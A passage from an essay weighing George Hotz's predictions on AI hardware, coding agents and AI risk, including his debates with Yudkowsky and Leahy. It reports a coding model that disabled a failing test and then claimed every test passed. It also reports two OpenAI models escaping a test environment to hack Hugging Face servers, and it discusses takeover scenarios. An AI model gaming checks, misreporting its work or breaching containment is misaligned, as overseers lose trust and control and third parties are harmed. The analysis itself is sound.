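Much of the saving comes from the gaming cards, though. By Hotz's 2023 figures, ten bare 7900 XTXs already cost about $8,000 per petaflop, but buyers lacked software that made them usable. tiny corp's computer sales bring in about $2 million a year, which would be roughly 80 to 130 tinyboxes at 2024 prices. The goal is still open, and tiny corp sells too few computers to have had much effect on the market.

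### Chip start-ups and Tenstorrent

Hotz thought Nvidia dominated because its rivals had built decent chips but failed to write good software for them. "The current crop of AI chip companies failed," he wrote in his founding post, and he told Fridman that Graphcore, Cerebras, Tenstorrent and Groq had good chips but terrible software. His test for any newcomer was whether it could write a full set of software for Nvidia's chips, which are well understood. If it couldn't, he argued, it had no hope of writing one for its own chip, which would be more specialised and probably worse.

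It is a good test, and he held his own company to it. He was less consistent about investors. He called them foolish for funding chip companies because they thought a 3% chance of success was enough, then ended the same post by saying that a 3% chance of dethroning Nvidia would make tiny corp "very very rich".

The forecast was partly right, in that software was the obstacle Hotz described but not a fatal one. Graphcore struggled to find customers, and SoftBank bought it in 2024. Groq and Cerebras did much better, largely by avoiding the software problem. They ran popular open models on their own chips and sold access over the internet, so their customers didn't have to write code for the hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion.

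That month Hotz made the narrower claim that only Google's and Nvidia's chips "have ever been seriously used for training". This was too strong, because Anthropic was already using Amazon's Trainium chips to train its models.

Hotz predicted that Tenstorrent would "pivot" to making general-purpose processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. He was partly right, because Tenstorrent did license RISC-V processor designs to other companies. But it was already developing them when he spoke, and he expected them to replace the rest of the business, which went on to release new AI accelerator cards in 2024 and 2025.

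### Twenty petaflops to a person

Hotz estimates the human brain's computing power at about 20 petaflops and has tried to make one person a unit of computing, like horsepower. By that measure, comma.ai's 40-petaflop cluster was "about two people" in 2023, and matching one person would take 28 red tinyboxes, costing $420,000 in total.

One way to arrive at 20 petaflops is to multiply 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. Only the first number is well established. A neuron may have closer to 10,000 connections. Many neurons fire about once a second on average, so 200 is probably far too high if an operation means one signal. With 10,000 connections and one signal a second, the estimate drops to 1 petaflop. But nobody knows how many operations it takes to reproduce what a connection does with a signal, and if it takes 100, the estimate rises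 to 100 petaflops. Reasonable assumptions can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 100 or more.

Hotz partly concedes this. When Fridman objected that people differ, Hotz replied, "It's just a unit," and he agreed that some operations do much more useful work than others. The unit is harmless, but the forecast that 20 petaflops of hardware will do what a person does is too vague to score, because the result depends on the software. By his measure, comma.ai had two people's worth of computing in 2023 and still couldn't train a car to drive unsupervised.

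### "A long way away"

In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Fridman asked Hotz who would win the race to AGI. Hotz said he thought "we're a long way away from that". He also said that even a GPT-12 wouldn't be AGI if OpenAI trained it only to predict text.

Hotz reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word learns to produce what people typically write. He had asked ChatGPT for rap lyrics and got the sort of verse people post under YouTube videos. To get something like AGI, he said, "you need probably RL in fancy environments", referring to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method he also wanted for openpilot. One objection is that predicting the next line of a good physics paper requires a lot of physics knowledge, so prediction needn't produce average work. But Hotz was right that next-word prediction gives a model no direct reward for solving a problem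 that nobody has solved in writing.

AI companies did turn to reinforcement learning. In 2024 they began using it to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks that come with tests. By January 2026 this training was standard for coding agents, which write and run code on their own. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), Tim Dettmers, a researcher who helped build a simpler alternative, writes that the usual approach uses "large-scale reinforcement learning systems" spread across hundreds of GPUs.

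Hotz's forecast about the method was right, and he made it when most public attention was on making text predictors bigger. His claim about GPT-12 is still unresolved and may remain so, because nobody is likely to build the model he described. The leading companies still begin with text prediction but no longer rely on it alone.

"A long way away" is too vague to score, but later evidence counts against it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding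 and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

AI results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with the view that these models only produce what people typically write. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently, and a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

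AGI would have to handle most intellectual work, though, and much of it is messier than a proof. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, describes tests in which models run vending machines, organise live events and manage a real café, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The models still struggled with complex real-world tasks in July 2026. He lists the nature of this gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Hotz could fairly cite the gap in his defence, but that defence is much narrower than the one he needed in 2023.

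He later dismissed AGI as a meaningless marketing word and compared it to rebranded Excel in a June 2025 interview, according to TBPN Digest (2025). His speaker biography for USENIX's Enigma 2016 conference came closer to giving a date. It calls AI "the last problem humanity will ever have to solve" and reports that he "thinks we have about 19 years left on this planet". If he meant this literally, the prediction points to about 2034 or 2035 and is still open. It is also hard to reconcile with "a long way away", unless he considered 11 or 12 years a long way.

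### His own use of AI coding tools

Hotz's most precise AI forecast was about his own coding. In June 2023 he wrote none of his code with GPT and compared using it to having someone from the freelance site Fiverr occasionally take over his keyboard. He told Fridman that he expected to start using AI coding plugins "a little bit" in two years (June 2025) and to rely heavily on AI in five (June 2028). He answered "Nothing" when Fridman asked what role would eventually be left for human programmers.

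Hotz described OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, as "the first model that's capable of programming (at all)". In *AI coding* (2025), he argued that a programming AI is best thought of as a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. In his view, the user is still programming, but in English, which is imprecise and gives different results each time. He cited a METR trial in which AI tools made developers feel 20% more productive but slowed them down by 19%. He added that he wasn't against AI and that people should use it where it suited their work.

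In 2023 Hotz imagined describing a small change to an AI "in a few years" and getting back a finished version that he could test and merge. That forecast was right. By early 2026 he was using Anthropic's Claude on tinygrad, with three sets of code changes in progress at once, according to WordSpike's summary of one of his live streams. He reviewed its work closely and objected to duplicated code and unnecessary fallback functions.

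Hotz then turned against coding agents, at least in public. After testing them for six months, he wrote in a 2026 post, *The Eternal Sloptember*, that they would be one of the software industry's most expensive mistakes. According to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*, he argued that language models imitate the statistical pattern of good code, so their mistakes get harder to spot as the models improve. One of his examples was a model that disabled a failing test and then reported that every test had passed. He concluded that today's language models would never truly be able to program.

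The complaint about hidden mistakes is serious, especially for large companies whose weaker programmers can't catch them. The conclusion was wrong by any ordinary standard, since models were already completing long programming tasks that come with tests. Hotz partly withdrew it in an essay on 21 June 2026, saying that he had probably been too harsh, according to Galstian (2026), in *Geohot on LLMs*. He said he was getting "some boost from the models" and was "pretty confident" that he was "getting better at using them". He still rejected the claim that useful models mean superintelligence is imminent, which he saw as a way of defending AI companies' valuations.

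The two-year forecast was right, give or take a few months. The clearest evidence of regular use, the six months of testing and the stream, dates from slightly after the June 2025 deadline, but before then he had already found a model that could program. The five-year forecast is open until June 2028. "Some boost" isn't heavy reliance, but he has two years left and was already running three jobs at once.

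## Dismissals of AI doom and the debates with Yudkowsky and Leahy

Hotz often mocks people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, but he has never said that AI is safe. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2023, Fridman asked him whether AI would kill everyone, as Eliezer Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known proponent of the view that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would almost certainly cause human extinction. Hotz replied, "Yes, but maybe for a different reason." A few minutes later he narrowed his answer, saying that AI would kill "everything we call society today" but not the human species, because killing the species is incredibly hard.

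Hotz had a different reason for concern, which was how people would use AI. He thought countries had avoided nuclear war partly because nuclear weapons achieve so little, since an attacker usually wants to rule a country and has little use for radioactive ruins. He expected countries to use AI because it is useful for smaller tasks, such as manipulating people. To him, the most obvious outcome was that everyone would watch an endless AI-generated video feed and forget to eat, or stop having children. The survivors would live somewhat like the Amish, with strong taboos against technology.

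Hotz had held a version of this view in 2020, when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligent civilisations elsewhere had probably blown themselves up or "wireheaded" themselves, meaning they stimulated their own pleasure centres and lost interest in anything else. His evidence was that nobody has reached Earth, even though he said self-copying probes could spread across the galaxy in about a million years, even travelling slower than light. But the rarity of intelligent life would explain their absence equally well. Their absence is also mild evidence against the takeover Yudkowsky fears, because an AI that had replaced its makers could have sent the probes itself.

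Hotz gave no date for the end of society, so that forecast is still open.

### Machines that need a chip factory

Hotz's main argument against extinction is that robots cannot copy themselves without most of an industrial economy, whereas living cells have copied themselves from the start. A robot needs microchips, and making them takes a factory supplied with machines and chemicals from all over the world. An AI that destroyed civilisation would therefore cut off its own supply of chips and probably die out, while some people would survive. Hotz expected superintelligence to arrive long before any machine as robust as a bird.

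He seems to be right about the order so far. AI has proved famous open problems in mathematics, and no machine can make its own chips.

But the argument only gives an AI a reason to wait before harming people. An AI with long-term aims could pay or deceive people into running the factories until robots could do the work. It could also copy its software onto existing computers. When the two men debated that August, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could build its machinery out of biology, since bacteria reproduce without chip factories. Hotz called this crazy and objected that it wasn't the usual story. His argument is strong against the prediction that an AI will kill everyone next year, but weak if the AI can wait 30 years.

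### Giving AI to everyone

Hotz thinks AI safety advocates are about to create the danger they fear. He argues that if governments and companies allow only one model, controlled by a trusted few, one mistake or one bad owner is enough for disaster. "There's no way you end up paper clipped if everybody has an AI," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. "Paper clipped" refers to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into them.

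Hotz trusted the public with AI because he thought good people outnumber bad ones, so giving it to everybody would put more of it in good hands. He also argued that the people who gain power are never the ones you would want to have it. He estimated that about 95% of the hackers he had known were good and about 95% of the business people were bad, though he admitted this might be bias. He said he could respect someone who thought nobody should have powerful AI, but not someone who wanted to reserve it for the authorities.

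Hotz didn't, however, think companies had to publish their models' weights (parameters), since the weights are what they sell. He objected to secrecy in the name of safety, and said OpenAI had used safety fears to hype GPT-2, a 2019 model that by then looked laughable.

A single bad person with a powerful AI may be enough to cause a catastrophe, however many good people have one too. Suppose a million people each have an AI that could end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it that way in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Ten trusted people would each need a chance of nearly 10% to produce the same risk. Hotz has a low opinion of powerful people, but he probably wouldn't put their chance that high, and most of the harm he expects from them is tyranny, which people can survive.

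His own 2020 remark that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every year makes this worse. It is a version of an old line of Yudkowsky's that puts the fall at one point every 18 months. Nobody has measured this, so the claim is too vague to score. But if the threshold fell from 160 now to 150 in ten years, the number of people above it on the standard IQ scale would rise from about 250,000 to 3.4 million.

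The calculation changes if the good people's AIs can stop the bad person's. Hotz understood this, and in the same 2020 conversation he contrasted cryptography, where the defender wins, with nuclear missiles, where building a warhead that splits into a hundred is much easier than shooting down the hundred. His case for open access depends on AI being more like cryptography. His examples of defence, an AI that blocks advertisements and one that spots propaganda aimed at its owner, are plausible, but a personal AI is much less help against an engineered virus.

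### The debate with Connor Leahy

In August 2023 Hotz debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, with Tim Scarfe moderating. Hotz opened by agreeing with Leahy that humanity was in deep trouble. He said he wasn't afraid to live among superintelligences, but was afraid of a small group having one when he did not. He compared this to a chicken farm, where the farmer rules the chickens because he is more intelligent, and argued that if governments restricted AI to people they trusted, everyone else would be in the chickens' position.

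Leahy agreed that misuse was a danger, and said that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than one that made paperclips. But he doubted that anyone would be able to control one. Researchers don't know how to make a superintelligence do what its owner wants, and giving everyone an AI doesn't help if the AIs don't do what their owners want. He thought that without hard technical progress, many superintelligences would deal with one another and ignore people.

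This is a better objection than the one about bad actors, and Hotz didn't have much of an answer to it. He said he would be nice to his AI, treat it as an equal "and hope for the best". He also said an AI would resent and kill people who tried to keep it in a box. That is very hard to reconcile with what he told Fridman two months earlier, when he called the idea of a machine rebelling against its creator "sci-fi B movie garbage".

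Leahy wanted to limit computing power as a precaution, to give researchers a few more years. Hotz thought any agreement strong enough to work would require an unbelievable degree of tyranny, and said he would rather die. He did accept one limit, that no organisation should hold 51% of the world's computing power. He took the figure from cryptocurrency, where anyone with a majority of the network's computing power can rewrite its recent records.

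Leahy replied that more than a hundred organisations already had enough computing power to "break the world" if they found the right software. If he is right, stopping anyone from reaching 51% protects people against a monopoly, but not against one of those organisations finding that software.

Scarfe's guests, Hotz and Leahy, also disagreed about human nature. Hotz said that people are unaligned with each other and mostly team up to beat somebody else, and gave the founding of America as an example. Leahy thought modern people were astonishingly good at cooperating, and that two strangers can usually meet without a fight. Their policies follow from this, since Leahy expects agreements to hold and wants a treaty, while Hotz doesn't and wants his own AI. Hotz said he would have his AI build him a spaceship so he could leave Earth at close to the speed of light, with a shield behind him to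 block all communication, which might save him but wouldn't protect anyone who stayed behind.

### Yudkowsky on speed

Hotz debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes on 15 August 2023, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Hotz accepted more of Yudkowsky's position than his reputation would suggest, agreeing that an AI could improve itself and that high intelligence can go with any goal. He rejected the idea that an AI in a server farm could suddenly become far more capable and kill everyone with microscopic diamond robots, and said such an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence.

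Yudkowsky replied that his argument didn't depend on a sudden jump. It depended on how large the gap between AI and people eventually becomes, and a gradual rise can produce the same gap. He compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons and hostile superintelligences to suns, and said that no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. Hotz pointed out that people can combine their abilities, as they did when a crowd played Garry Kasparov at chess over the internet. Yudkowsky said that no crowd, however much it practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15.

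Hotz kept returning to timing because he thought people needed it to decide when to act. He thought politicians would want to know whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away, and that a slow rise would leave time to solve the technical problems. Yudkowsky thought the end point was much easier to predict than the date, and that the researchers he had watched wouldn't solve the problem even with more time.

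The next day, Hotz set out his figures in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). He estimated the computing power of the world's machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is a million petaflops) and that of its people at 160,000 zettaflops, based on his usual figure of 20 petaflops per person and a population of 8 billion. Machines would need about 16 doublings to match people, which would take until the late 2080s at four years per doubling. He concluded that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable".

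The calculation is sensitive to the growth rate. Hotz said the world added about 0.5 zettaflops a year to its existing 2. If that 25% growth compounds, the total doubles about every three years and the machines catch up in the 2070s. If the total doubles every year instead, they catch up around 2040. Cutting the brain estimate from 20 petaflops to 1 removes only about four doublings. An AI also doesn't have to match all of humanity's computing power to be dangerous because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate, people combine their thinking badly.

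Hotz ended his post by imagining an economy that doubles every two years, which he thought sounded "awesome". Such an economy would grow about a thousandfold in 20 years. As Yudkowsky argued about gradual growth, whether that is good depends on who controls the economy.

"Slow" is too vague to score, though the length of task that AI can complete has recently been doubling every few months. Hotz did make one dated forecast, that there would be no superintelligence within ten years, or by August 2033, which is still open. He seems not to have been entirely sure of it, because he also allowed that AI might surpass people at every task in that time. He cited as a precedent his own prediction, which he dated to 2015, that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. That precedent is poor, given Waymo's driverless service in Arizona and the five-month goal Hotz set himself in December 2015.

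Hotz also argued that physics leaves machines little room to surpass the brain. He wrote that the brain is close to the Landauer limit, the least energy with which a computer can erase one bit of information. By his own figures of 20 watts and 20 petaflops, however, the brain uses about 300,000 times that energy on each operation. Even if every operation erases a thousand bits, the brain is 300 times above the limit. The limit also doesn't restrict how large a machine can be, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

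His point about search is better. He wrote that a superintelligence couldn't guess a modern encryption key, so we should expect it to fail at other searches too, including designing diamond robots on the first attempt. But cryptographers design keys so that a near miss gives no clue to the right answer, and in nature near misses usually do give clues. In the debate, Hotz noted that AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had learned from past experiments. Yudkowsky answered that it hadn't needed any new ones.

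Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that Hotz and Yudkowsky never isolated their disagreements and worked through them one at a time. Another viewer argued in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* that Hotz was right to care about timing but never dealt with the claim that nobody can predict it.

### Could AIs cooperate against people?

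Late in the debate they did find a clear disagreement. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to cooperate with one another and leave people out. Hotz expected them to fight each other forever, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Yudkowsky thought superintelligences would find a way to cooperate even if they played only once. Hotz was "99% sure" that they couldn't.

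MIRI researchers had found a solution for one special kind of program. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate, and a program that plans to defect can't take advantage of them. Hotz objected that this doesn't work for programs in general. He expected AIs to remain huge tables of numbers that nobody can interpret, so one AI could hardly prove anything about another. He added that the last thing he would do in a negotiation is hand over his source code.

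These are good objections to AIs reading each other's minds, but the AIs may not have to. Each could write a small, readable program to negotiate for it and keep its own workings private. By 2026 AI models were writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so an AI that nobody can interpret can still produce something that others can verify. Each side would still have to know that the other will do what its negotiator agreed to, and nobody has a general solution to that.

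Hotz's conclusion is weaker than his technical point. People can't solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma either, but they still form companies and armies because they meet repeatedly and can punish those who cheat. Hotz himself had told Leahy that people team up when there is someone else to beat, and AIs could team up against humanity for the same reason.

It is also unclear why a permanent war between superintelligences would be good for the people living near it. Hotz said the AIs would go after easier resources first, such as Jupiter, and that anything later was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky replied that exponential growth doesn't leave that much time between the AIs going after Jupiter and going after Earth. The prediction that AIs can't cooperate is still open.

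### Harm that nobody asked for

Hotz's third argument was that the danger comes from bad people giving AI instructions, rather than from AI doing harm independently. "If the thing writes viruses, it's because the human told it to write viruses," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023.

There is now some evidence bearing on that claim. On 11 July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a locked test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*, the models broke in to steal the answers, and OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the benchmark. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, add that the models reached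 the open internet from the test environment.

Hotz's claim that machines do no harm unless a person tells them to was wrong. He could say that people started this, since OpenAI told its models to hack things, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had built the sealed environment to prevent that kind of thing. His own 2026 complaint about coding agents included a small counterexample, the model that disabled a failing test.

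Hotz has a better case on rebellion. In the Hugging Face breach, the models were pursuing a task people had given them, by a route those people would have forbidden, rather than turning on their creators. But that is much closer to what Yudkowsky's side has always worried about, since the AI in the paperclip story also acts without hatred.

OpenAI disclosed the breach within two weeks, and Hugging Face confirmed it. The breach supports one step in Yudkowsky's argument, that a capable system will sometimes take a harmful route to an ordinary goal. It doesn't settle whether AI will cause extinction, because his argument also depends on a later step that the incident didn't test, an AI so capable that people can't correct it afterwards.

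### His view in 2026

Hotz has become more scornful since 2023, but he doesn't seem to have changed his mind. In a blog post from about June 2026, quoted in Feedbagel's *A critical rant on Berkeley's AI culture and tech scene*, he described the area's AI scene as a cult of "atheistic hedonists" who need AI doom to be true to justify their life choices. In 2023 he had told Fridman that everyone should be scared of these systems, and complained about who would control them. By 2026 he was focusing more on the motives of people who are scared. Some of them may well have bad motives, but that doesn't affect whether an AI can escape from its test environment.
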